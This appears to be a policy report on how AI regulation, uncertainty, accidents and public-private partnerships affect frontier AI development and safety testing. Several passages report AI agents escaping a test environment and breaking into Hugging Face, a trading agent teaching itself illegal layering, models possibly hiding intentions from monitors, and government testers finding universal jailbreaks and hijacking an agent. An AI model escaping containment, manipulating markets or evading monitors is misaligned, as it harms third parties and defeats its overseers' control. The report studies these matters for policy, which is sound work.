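The 95% confidence interval for regulation runs from −4.0% to 9.7%, so regulation may have had no effect. The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

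The 1.7% comes from an index that measures how tightly a country regulates its product markets in general and doesn't single out privacy or AI safety rules. The calculation also treats regulation as separate from the other factors, although regulation may influence them. If a privacy law drives away American investors, for example, part of the damage will be counted under venture capital. The figure is therefore closer to regulation's direct effect than to its total effect.

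Tomić and Dragičević also counted patents before and after three major European policies. After the GDPR, European patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 23%, compared with 47% in the United States. Higher-quality patents, which they identified by counting the countries involved, grew more in Europe, by 71% compared with 44%. But a privacy law creates demand for security technology, so these patents could increase even if the law suppressed the apps and advertising businesses that depend on personal data.

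Their evidence on the EU's AI Act is weaker still. European AI patents grew faster than American ones, but the period they treat as following the Act's adoption is a single year, 2021. The European Commission only proposed the Act that year, and the EU adopted it in 2024. At most, the patents show how inventors behaved while lawmakers were discussing AI rules.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the United States leads because of structural advantages that Europe has not reproduced, including deep capital markets, a large single market, lenient bankruptcy laws, and success in attracting foreign talent. The American internet giants were also well established before the GDPR took effect.

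In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi blames regulation much more than Bradford does. He argues that the accumulated burden of compliance diverts companies' money from research to documentation. He also criticizes Europe's fragmented markets, so he and Bradford disagree mainly about how much regulation matters.

Bradford's explanation is more convincing for the invention of technology than for its spread. Shallow capital markets may explain why Europeans build few frontier models, but not why a finished American product would reach Europe late. In 2024 Meta withheld a new AI model from the EU, and Apple delayed a set of AI features there. Both companies blamed regulation, which they had an interest in doing. Apple's complaint concerned a competition law, but European customers did have to wait.

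The structural evidence suggests that the United States would be unlikely to fall as far behind as Europe if it adopted a few safety rules, because it would keep its investors, universities and single market. The rules could still seriously hinder a particular product, even if regulation explains little of the gap between the United States and Europe.

### Uncertainty about the rules

Uncertainty about regulation may hurt companies more than regulation itself. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review for the Brookings Institution by Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), found mixed evidence on whether regulation suppresses innovation, but more consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation discourages investment, especially by small firms. In one study it cites, the first company with a new type of device spent about a third longer in US review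 than the companies that followed. The delay shrank when regulators published objective guidance.

Uncertainty about future rules can lead a company to delay a project even when it expects the project to be profitable. In a hypothetical case, a company can spend $10 million on a product that will earn $16 million if the rules are light and $6 million if they are strict. If both are equally likely, the product will earn $11 million on average, for an expected profit of $1 million. If the company waits until it knows the rules, it will invest only if they are light, which gives it a 50% chance of a $6 million profit, or an expected profit of $3 million. Waiting is therefore the better choice as long as it costs less than $2 million.

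A company in a close race has more to lose by waiting, so uncertainty about future rules probably delays frontier developers less than it delays their smaller customers. It may also lead a frontier developer to avoid a long project that a new rule could make worthless and choose one that pays off sooner.

The Brookings review does not show that clear rules are always better for innovation than unclear ones. A ban, for example, can be clear and still prevent innovation. Some of the review's evidence, such as a study of uncertainty about monetary policy, is also only distantly related to technology regulation. Governments can reduce uncertainty by writing stable rules or by convincingly promising to write none, but companies may doubt a promise of no rules if they expect an accident to change voters' minds.

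This creates a problem for Winter and Bullock, who want governments to prepare now and decide later how strictly to regulate. Until governments decide, companies won't know which rules to expect. Officials could reduce this uncertainty by announcing in advance which evidence would lead to which rule.

American policy adds to the uncertainty. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considers onerous. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that the order, though intended to free companies from regulation, may disrupt innovation because companies can't tell which state laws will survive.

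### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It mainly requires developers to publish information. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but legislators agreed to bring it close to the California law. In the EU, a code of practice describes how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies do not have to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act.

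| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | The duties behind it began in August 2025 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Safety chapter: generally above 10²⁵ |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Assess severe risks, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model |
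| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger |

California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state also protects employees who report dangers. The EU code goes further than the American laws by asking companies to use outside evaluators in many cases. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

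None of these rules requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model. They could still delay a release if a company needed extra weeks to assess risks or write its reports. But the leading developers had published safety frameworks before the laws took effect, so much of the work was not new.

No causal study has yet measured how these laws affect release dates, costs or investment. Such a study would be difficult because the laws are recent and cover only a few companies. Those companies all sell in the same places, so researchers have no similar unregulated frontier developers to compare them with. Release dates also depend on chips, competitors and training results.

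The companies continued to release stronger models throughout 2026, after SB 53 took effect. That makes a severe slowdown unlikely, but it can't rule out a delay of a few days or weeks. The clearest government interruption, the withdrawal of Fable 5 for almost three weeks, resulted from a federal order, not from any of these laws.

The American fines are too small to slow the leading developers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes. A developer has more reason to fear bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses its own published promises as evidence. A European fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be much harder to ignore.

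Companies seem more worried about audits than about publishing reports. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI industry, on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. This suggests that OpenAI expected such audits to be a real burden, though lobbying can't show how large the burden would be.

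### Whether accidents slow innovation more than precautions

Supporters of safety rules often argue that a serious accident would slow AI more than precautions would. Their usual example is nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the government stopped licensing new plants for about a year and then demanded expensive changes, including to reactors already being built. Regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012.

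The decline began before the accident, which was not its main cause. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly while construction costs and interest rates were rising. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The accident made a recovery less likely and raised the cost of the plants that utilities did finish.

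Much of that cost came from new safety rules, so opponents of regulation can use the same history to argue that precautions killed the industry. But it is more useful to compare cheap precautions before an accident with expensive ones after it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators misread the problem, as operators at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The reactor's manufacturer did not clearly warn other plants. A warning and better training would have cost very little compared with rebuilding half-finished plants.

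Medical implants provide better evidence that an accident can harm innovation well beyond the product that failed. Around 1990, problems with jaw implants and silicone breast implants led to many lawsuits. The leading maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the material. DuPont and other suppliers then became reluctant to sell to any implant maker, because the sales brought them little revenue and a large legal risk.

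Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants and compared patents for all other implants with patents for other medical devices. Implant patents fell by 36%. American firms' patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most of these lawsuits, and patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of fewer dangerous products.

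AI has similar supply chains, and the frontier developer is often in DuPont's position. It sells one general-purpose model to thousands of companies, some of which use it in risky fields that bring the developer little revenue. If the developer had to pay for every injury those companies caused, it might stop serving medicine or biology before it slowed its research. DuPont's own research did not decline, and a frontier developer's might not either, but its customers could lose access to a model they can't build themselves.

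Most lawsuits do less damage. In a 2024 study, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. When patients sued over a type of device, the company they sued became about 40% less likely to submit new devices of that type to the FDA. The drop lasted about seven years on average, until the litigation ended. The company's patenting did not slow, other types of device were unaffected, and the devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer. Accidents can also increase innovation. After widespread news coverage of accidents with CT scanners, the whole industry produced more inventions, particularly ones that reduced radiation risk.

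In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately barred its frontier models from research in which they could run code or reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it published this account on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

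Outsiders can check only part of that claim. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that the computing power for investigating the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small amount for a company of this size. Work on customer products continued. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 16 days after announcing the pause, but has not said when it would have released the model had it not paused training.

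The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. The company now monitors its most capable models while they train and take tests that involve tools, and it estimates that this increases the computing power needed for that work by about 20%. With the same number of chips, it can therefore do about a sixth less of the work, which over a year is equivalent to losing almost nine weeks. The pause lasted two weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* adds that monitoring has limits, because a model that detects it can learn to hide its intentions.

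So far, this accident does not show that skipping precautions slows a company more than taking them. If the monitoring had prevented only this break-in, it might have slowed OpenAI's research more than the accident did. That comparison leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and the risk of a worse accident. It also assumes that OpenAI could have continued without the monitoring. In fact, the company ended up with both the pause and the monitoring, so waiting postponed the delay from the precaution and added one from the accident.

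No AI accident has yet led governments to stop development for years. If a worse one did, the comparison with nuclear power would be closer.

Axios reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause after the break-in because China would not stop. American officials had no comparable rival when they stopped licensing reactors in 1979. But the government did take Fable 5 offline, so the next accident seems more likely to lead to a short interruption of one model than a long ban on all of them.

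## What counts as a public-private partnership

Governments and AI companies can react after something goes wrong, as they did with Fable 5, or agree beforehand how they will work together. People often call such an agreement a public-private partnership, but they use the term for both a 30-year motorway contract and a promise that nobody can enforce.

### From motorways to AI models

The term "public-private partnership" is most precise in infrastructure. The World Bank's *PPP Reference Guide* (2021) acknowledges that no single definition is accepted internationally, but the bank's own is a common starting point. It describes a long-term contract between a government and a company for a public asset or service, in which the company takes on significant risk and management responsibility and is paid according to its performance. In the OECD's definition, given in the European Court of Auditors'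 *Public Private Partnerships in the EU* (2018), the company also funds the service.

In a typical motorway partnership, the company raises the money, designs and builds the road, and then maintains it for 20 to 30 years. The government starts paying only when the road opens, and the amount usually depends on how much traffic the road carries or how reliably it stays open. Because the company pays for repairs, it has a good reason to build a road that needs few. Each partner is supposed to bear the risks it can manage best, so the company often bears the risk of construction delays and the government the risk of changes in the law.

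Most AI arrangements that people call partnerships lack at least one of these features. For example, the announced terms of CAISI's testing agreements do not tie payment to how safe a model turns out to be. The World Bank's *What PPP is Not* excludes similar arrangements in other fields, such as a voluntary network in which American agencies and health insurers share information about fraud. Some of the excluded arrangements involve little capital investment, and in others the partners promise only to do their best.

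AI arrangements better fit the looser definition, which requires only that the two sides share work, resources or risk over time toward an agreed public goal. This is close to what political scientists call collaborative governance, which *Balancing Business-Centred and Government-Oriented Approaches in Interactive Regulatory Networks* (2024) describes as a balanced partnership with shared authority and responsibility. The looser definition doesn't require a balance of power, but each side must keep contributing something, which rules out a summit meeting or a ministry's subscription to a chatbot.

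### How partnership differs from the alternatives

Governments can influence AI companies in ways other than partnerships, and companies can also act without government involvement. The arrangements differ in who makes the decisions, who pays, who bears the risk and what happens when a company leaves.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | Who bears the risk | If the company leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
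| Partnership | Both, on the matters they share | Both, in money, staff or access | Both, as they agree | Both lose the other's contribution |
| Procurement | Government chooses what to buy | Government | Company, for failing to deliver | It loses the contract and may owe damages |
| Voluntary pledge | Each company | Each company | Company and the public | Its reputation suffers |
| Self-regulation | An industry body | Companies | Companies and the public | It may lose its membership or certificate |
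| Licensing | Government | Company, to comply | Company and the public | It may not operate |
| Nationalisation | Government | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | It has no such choice |

Real arrangements often mix these types. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for private standards, which companies adopt voluntarily after an open process that includes many interested groups. They call this a "second-best" approach for when practical limits rule out the ideal one. It is closer to self-regulation than to partnership, but it could become a partnership if a government committed staff or testing facilities to the work.

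### Sharing tests, early access and security

Testing agreements, such as CAISI's, are the simplest form of AI partnership. The company provides a model and the government provides testers, some of whom know classified facts about weapons or foreign hackers. This is supposed to reduce the cost of finding dangerous abilities, and to shorten the delay before a release if the two sides avoid repeating each other's tests.

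Early access for defenders is meant to reduce what society loses when a company holds back a model that is both useful and dangerous. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, called Project Glasswing, is one example. A company can run such a program alone, but it becomes a partnership if the government takes a continuing part, such as by helping choose the recipients or sharing what it knows about threats.

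Security cooperation addresses the cost of protecting a model's weights from theft. RAND has defined five levels of security, and the top two are meant to stop determined foreign governments. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company had yet reached the third level. Stronger security could mean vetting employees' finances and family ties, banning personal devices and making staff work in windowless rooms.

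A company that took these precautions alone would probably lose recruits to its competitors. It could also break American law, which generally doesn't let an employer reject non-citizens unless the government requires it. A government can provide intelligence and trained investigators, and it can remove the recruiting disadvantage by requiring the same precautions of every company. The precautions would still slow research.

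### A partnership for AI defence

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, propose a much larger security partnership. They want the United States and its allies to find out how enemies could use the most advanced AI, and to prepare defences.

Besides testing commercial products, researchers would build and train models to do harm, under strict security, much as vaccine scientists work with dangerous viruses. They would learn what an enemy could achieve, which signs might reveal an attempt, and which countermeasures worked. They would also study how people might lose control of a highly capable model.

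Companies have little commercial reason to do such work and lack the necessary intelligence about foreign threats. Governments have the intelligence but can't match the companies' money, staff and computing power. Zelikow and colleagues would therefore put a public body between them, starting with the American and British AI safety institutes. Its staff would work closely with the companies and protect their trade secrets. It would pass relevant findings to regulators but would not itself regulate the industry.

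The essay lists terms for the two sides to negotiate and doesn't propose a finished contract. Companies might receive:

- long contracts that depend less on each year's government budget
- priority for advanced chips, and help with building permits and electricity
- access to government data, and help with visas for foreign staff
- guidelines that reduce their legal risk if they follow them
- intelligence about threats, and protection for their data centers

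In return, companies would contribute expertise and computing time to the defensive work and follow the government's safety and security rules. They might also have to serve other businesses on set terms, as American law once required of railroads. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how far companies can expand into related businesses, so that they don't use public support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

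The government would pay the companies for their services, and could gain more influence by also investing in them. Zelikow and colleagues warn against relying too much on nationalisation or "blunt coercion", but they also say that the Defense Production Act, an American law, lets the president force companies to take part. Companies might therefore be unable to refuse a partnership. The president could also use the act to claim chips ahead of other customers.

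The partnership is supposed to reduce the resources needed to protect models and to study threats that no company could investigate alone. But several of the benefits, such as chips, permits and electricity, would help a company build more powerful models whether or not safety work took fewer resources. These benefits compensate the company for the defensive work without reducing the scarce talent and computing power it requires. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge that this work could compete with the companies' own projects for those resources.

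### Shared standards and private auditors

Other proposals aim to reduce uncertainty about what the government will expect. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) proposes that governments and companies write standards together and that private auditors do much of the checking. The proposal was developed at Harvard Kennedy School from 49 interviews with technology executives, members of Congress and congressional staff, and from an analysis of 150 AI bills. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) presents the full study.

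The government first sets a policy goal through a law, regulation or executive order. Government, industry and civil society groups then agree on how to measure whether an AI system meets it. To keep one large company from taking over, leadership of the standards body would rotate, and agencies, civil society groups and independent auditors would share oversight.

Private auditors would check systems against these standards before and after release, and award certificates at several levels. Regulators could follow the results on a live dashboard. A company with a certificate might get faster regulatory approval or temporary protection from liability. Legislatures and courts would decide how developers, the businesses that use their systems, and end users should share responsibility for harm. Lessons from audits and lawsuits would inform the next version of the standards.

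Carvão and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that trades securities for a bank. Regulators notice strange price movements, and an independent auditor investigates and finds that the agent has taught itself layering, an illegal trick in which a trader places orders to move the price, profits from the movement and then cancels the orders. The regulator, industry and civil society groups update the standards to require a test for layering, and firms that don't comply become liable.

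The example shows how this approach could be improved after a mistake. That may be acceptable when the harm is a few weeks of distorted prices, but waiting for a mistake would be a poor way to discover that an AI model can help someone start a pandemic. For such dangers, the standards would have to include good tests before anyone had seen a failure.

The incentives also suit some industries better than others. Faster approval is valuable for a medical device, which needs approval anyway, but American law doesn't generally require a license to release a frontier model. Liability protection would be worth more than faster approval to a frontier developer, but it would leave injured people with less protection if the audit missed something. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that the market for AI audits did not yet exist when they wrote, and that audits could become "theater". They want the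 standards to also include ways to evaluate the auditors.

If the model works, companies will know earlier what they have to do, and customers will have a reason to prefer the more careful ones. The audits are still an added expense. Voluntary certificates also relieve competitive pressure less than a requirement on everyone would, so it matters a lot who must submit to an audit.

### An allied project to build frontier models

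Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes furthest toward joint ownership, proposing that the United States, its allies and leading companies pool their money and build the largest computing clusters and models together. Members could include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The project would grow in five phases:

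1. The members agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before it is available.
2. They build a cluster and train a frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the process on a larger scale, probably every one to two years.
4. Private and national frontier projects join, and chipmakers sell their best chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership.
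5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with rivals such as China, which would not be members.

Belfield compares this with the program that developed the F-35 fighter jet. Allies helped pay for the jet and received access and work according to their contributions, while the United States kept control. The American government would probably make the final decisions in the AI partnership too. Allies and companies would negotiate terms before joining, and the government would consult them. They would have no formal vote, but they could protest or withdraw.

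Governments, companies and large investors would share the costs. Companies would contribute expertise and accept military-style security, and in return they could profit from frontier AI. They might use the jointly trained model over the internet, or a member country could license them to run and adapt a copy. They could also buy the partnership's older chips once it had finished training with them.

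A company's right to withdraw would mean much less by the fourth phase. If the partnership had an exclusive claim to the newest chips, a company that left could no longer build a frontier model. It could still build smaller ones, so this would not be outright nationalisation, but it would be in nearly the same position as a company without a license.

The main safety risk Belfield wants to reduce comes from racing. A partnership well ahead of everyone else could take time to test its AI systems without losing customers to a rival. This fits the race models in which fewer competitors mean less danger. The partnership would not help much if China stayed close behind, or if Chinese leaders responded by speeding up.

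Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, not measurements. Belfield also admits that reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power, add bureaucracy and leave less room for different approaches. The F-35 itself is notorious for delays and overspending.

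The financial argument has weakened since 2024. Belfield expected the largest clusters to become so expensive that a company would have to risk its future to build one, and thought a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need state help. Goldman Sachs now expects companies to spend $7 trillion. Although that total covers the whole industry rather than a single cluster, it suggests that private investors may keep paying for longer than Belfield assumed. If they do, governments would have to justify the project mainly by its effect on safety.

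### Promises and threats

As signed, the White House accord on audits and outside evaluation is a voluntary pledge. It has no penalties, so a company that breaks it will mainly risk its reputation. The accord could become a partnership if the government did some of the continuing work, such as checking auditors or sharing test results. It wouldn't need penalties, since companies also take part in testing agreements voluntarily.

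A testing scheme that the government calls voluntary is harder to classify if a company that refuses may face export controls on its models. The government and the company share work, as in a partnership, but the threat of export controls gives the government much of the power it would have under a licensing system, without the published criteria and right of appeal that a good licensing law would provide.

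The threat can matter even if it is vague. If a company sees a 20% chance that refusing a test would cost it $500 million in sales, its expected loss is $100 million, so it will accept any test that costs less than that, whether or not the test is useful. A scheme is a partnership if a company that refuses would lose only the help of the government's testers, but it is effectively licensing if the company could no longer sell its model.

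Such a scheme may still make AI safer. But if companies cooperate because they fear the alternative, its success is evidence for compulsory testing and only weak evidence of what voluntary partnership can achieve.

### What infrastructure partnerships delivered

Infrastructure partnerships have a much longer record than AI partnerships, and their results are mixed. The European Court of Auditors examined 12 projects in France, Greece, Ireland and Spain that had received EU money. Seven of the nine completed projects finished between two months and more than four years late. Five motorways in Greece and Spain needed almost €1.5 billion in additional public money. But all nine completed projects had good standards of service and maintenance.

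The auditors also found that partnerships could get large projects started sooner. Greece arranged 744 kilometers of motorway through three tenders, whereas two older sections totaling 82 kilometers had taken up to 20 years and 31 tenders. It later cut back two of the new projects, partly because of the financial crisis. The auditors noted that conventional projects often run late too, but they had no matched group of them for comparison. Their findings therefore show that partnership doesn't prevent delays, but not that it causes them.

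The clearest extra cost is private borrowing. Britain used private money for schools, hospitals and other public buildings under its Private Finance Initiative, which began in the early 1990s. According to the BBC's *PFI deals 'costing taxpayers billions'*, Britain's spending watchdog found that one group of schools cost 40% more than it would have with government borrowing, and one hospital 70% more. The Treasury replied that it approved only contracts that offered value for money.

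*The Impact of Public-Private Partnerships (PPPs) in Infrastructure, Health and Education* (Fabre and Straub, 2021) cites estimates that private capital for such projects costs two to five percentage points more than public borrowing. The difference adds up over a long contract. A government that borrows £100 million at 4% and repays it in equal amounts over 30 years pays about £173 million in total, compared with about £242 million at 7%.

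Higher interest can be worth paying if the investors really take over the risk. Hospitals built under the British scheme were more likely to stay within budget, but their builders had charged more from the start to cover possible problems. Fabre and Straub found no robust evidence that the scheme made projects more efficient, especially in health and education. Britain stopped using it for new projects in 2018.

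Governments can also end up bearing risks they had transferred to companies. Fabre and Straub report that 59 highway partnerships in Chile, Colombia and Peru went through 535 renegotiations between 1993 and 2010, or about nine each. A company that expects to renegotiate has less reason to make a realistic offer, because it can ask for more money once the government depends on it. In Britain, the failures of the London Underground contractor Metronet and the construction firm Carillion cost taxpayers hundreds of millions of pounds.

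Some of these problems came from poor management. *Government’s use of private finance for infrastructure*, from the UK Parliament, blames badly drafted contracts, inefficient procurement and poor handling of risk, and adds that officials often chose private finance because it kept debt off the government's books. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) warns that a shortage of qualified staff can lead to poor scrutiny. The World Bank traces many failures to departures from its standard model, but the European audit shows that long contracts with shared risk can also go badly.

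A partnership's results depend heavily on what the partners are building and whether the government can check it. Fabre and Straub explain that partnerships suit roads fairly well because a contract can specify a good road and inspectors can verify it. The quality of a school or hospital is harder to verify, so a company may save money by lowering it. Frontier AI safety is probably even harder to verify, because a model may pass every test and still behave dangerously in a situation that nobody tried. Paying a company for passing tests could therefore encourage it to prepare for those tests and neglect other dangers.

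AI also changes too fast for a traditional partnership contract. Most of the six information technology projects in the European audit were poorly suited to long contracts for this reason, and frontier models change much faster than those systems did. A shorter agreement would be easier to update but would give a company less reason to invest in equipment or staff that take years to pay off.

No company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so a contract cannot transfer the largest AI risks to a company. A government therefore gains more from an AI partnership that gives it early information and a way to stop a dangerous release than from one that promises compensation afterward.

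## The claim that shared testing and expertise make safety cheaper

Early information can help a company as well as a government. If outside testers find a flaw while engineers are still working on a model, the company may fix it with less work and less delay than it would need later. The claim that partnerships make safety cheaper in this way has four premises:

1. Companies underinvest in safety knowledge because others share its benefits.
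2. Governments have knowledge and skills that companies lack.
3. Sharing tests and findings avoids duplicated work.
4. Findings arrive early enough for companies to fix problems without a long delay.

### Safety knowledge as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI safety. A company pays the full cost of its safety measures, but much of the benefit goes to other people, so markets may provide too little safety. Each company can also wait for a rival to pay for safety research.

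An invented example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose R million dollars of shared safety research is worth 6√R million dollars to each of five companies. A company that considers only its own gain stops paying when another dollar of research is worth just a dollar to it:

6 / (2√R) = 1, so R = 9

Once one company has spent $9 million, none of the others has a reason to add anything. If the five companies decided together, they would count everyone's gain:

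5 × 6 / (2√R) = 1, so R = 225

Together they would spend 25 times as much. The multiple depends on the square root, an assumption about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The calculation also leaves out the public's gain, which would justify spending more.

But companies can keep some safety knowledge to themselves. A secret way of making a model more reliable may win customers, so a company has a commercial reason to develop it. Sharing can also be risky. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it may help a competitor or a hostile government.

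Companies have more reason to invest in discoveries they can keep secret, but secrecy also means that each company has to pay to discover the same things. Governments can help by spreading knowledge that makes models safer without making them much more powerful. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, so that other companies could build something similar.

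The argument fails if public money only replaces what companies would have spent, so that their own safety teams shrink as government testing grows. It also fails if each finding stays with the company whose model the government tested. That has become more likely since June 2026, when the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If CAISI now reports a flaw privately to one company, the same flaw may remain in four other companies' models.

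### What government testers found

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test models under voluntary agreements. The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the government access to new models before and after release (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). NIST says the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 also allow experts from other agencies to take part in evaluations.

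OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published in September, describe the results in detail.

| Testers and product | Access and time | Problems found | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then tests of the released product from July 2025 | Two new security flaws | Fixed both within one business day |
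| UK AISI: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototype safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and internal policies, from May to August 2025 | More than a dozen detailed reports, mostly on safeguards against biological misuse | Changed the products, enforced policies better and retrained classifiers |
| Both: classifiers for models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Early classifiers, unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores, over about a year | Several kinds of flaws, including universal jailbreaks | Patched some flaws and redesigned the safeguards after one |

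A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different requests. By the end of the work with OpenAI, UK AISI's testers could find one only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. During the tests, OpenAI had switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts, so a real attacker would probably have lost access before finding one.

The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent show how combining skills can help. CAISI's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent. The attack succeeded about half the time, and it could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

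None of this proves that the testers had to work for a government. The published descriptions of these attacks contain no mention of secret intelligence, and a private security firm could hire people with the same skills. Governments have a clearer advantage in testing for risks from nuclear weapons and foreign spies, where much of the knowledge is classified, but outsiders can't check how much that knowledge improves the tests.

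A company may also trust a government body with access it would not give a private firm. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says its tests benefited from private tools and details of the companies' safeguards. Its director, Beaumont (2025), writes in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

Expertise is of little use if there are too few experts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but reports that UK AISI had more than three times as many employees. CAISI had only about $15 million for 2026, including a loan. The safety documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several flaws that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found flaws that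 nobody published.

The case for government expertise would fail if government testers stopped finding serious flaws that the company's own staff and contractors had missed. A company could check this by listing the problems it knows about before each government report arrives.

### Whether sharing removes duplicated work

Testers can share methods more easily than results, because each new model needs new tests. UK AISI gives away its testing software, so the companies, universities and other governments that use it do not each have to write their own. NIST confirmed that the American and British institutes also worked together on the tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025.

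However, the companies ran their own tests in addition to the governments'. OpenAI spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards in three campaigns and also hired other outside testers. Its engineers built special versions for UK AISI and met its staff about once a week. Anthropic's staff were in daily contact with government testers during critical phases. Neither company mentions dropping a test because a government had already done it.

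Extra tests can still be worth the money if they find different flaws. Anthropic's public bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, bring in many reports from people with varied skills, while specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws. The partnership may therefore lower the cost of finding each serious flaw even though the company spends more on testing overall. Supporters who promise cheaper safety should say whether they mean a lower cost per flaw or lower total spending.

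In 2026 the US government added layers of testing. Some officials complained that the June executive order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the reviews overlapped.

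Governments can also run tests one after another when they could run them at the same time. The White House reportedly made the British testers wait in September 2026, and a senior American official later said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute normally tests models before their public release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, notes that Anthropic had already launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22.

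A company could check whether a partnership removes duplication by counting the separate tests of each model and the weeks they add before release. If each new partner adds a test and none is dropped, sharing has not shortened the process.

### Finding problems early enough to fix them

Fixing a flaw is less likely to delay a release if testers find it early. Suppose a flaw takes six weeks to fix. If testers find it eight weeks before the planned release, the company can fix it in time. If they find it one week before, the company must either delay the release by five weeks or release the product with the flaw.

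UK AISI's work with OpenAI avoided this problem by continuing through two product launches. The institute attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. This let OpenAI fix some problems before release. CAISI found the two flaws only after the product's release, but they were quick to repair.

Most of these repairs involved software, company policies or classifiers outside the main model. Engineers can often change those in days. If testers found that the model itself had learned to deceive users, the company might have to retrain it and repeat the tests. The quick repairs of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how long the most worrying problems would take to fix.

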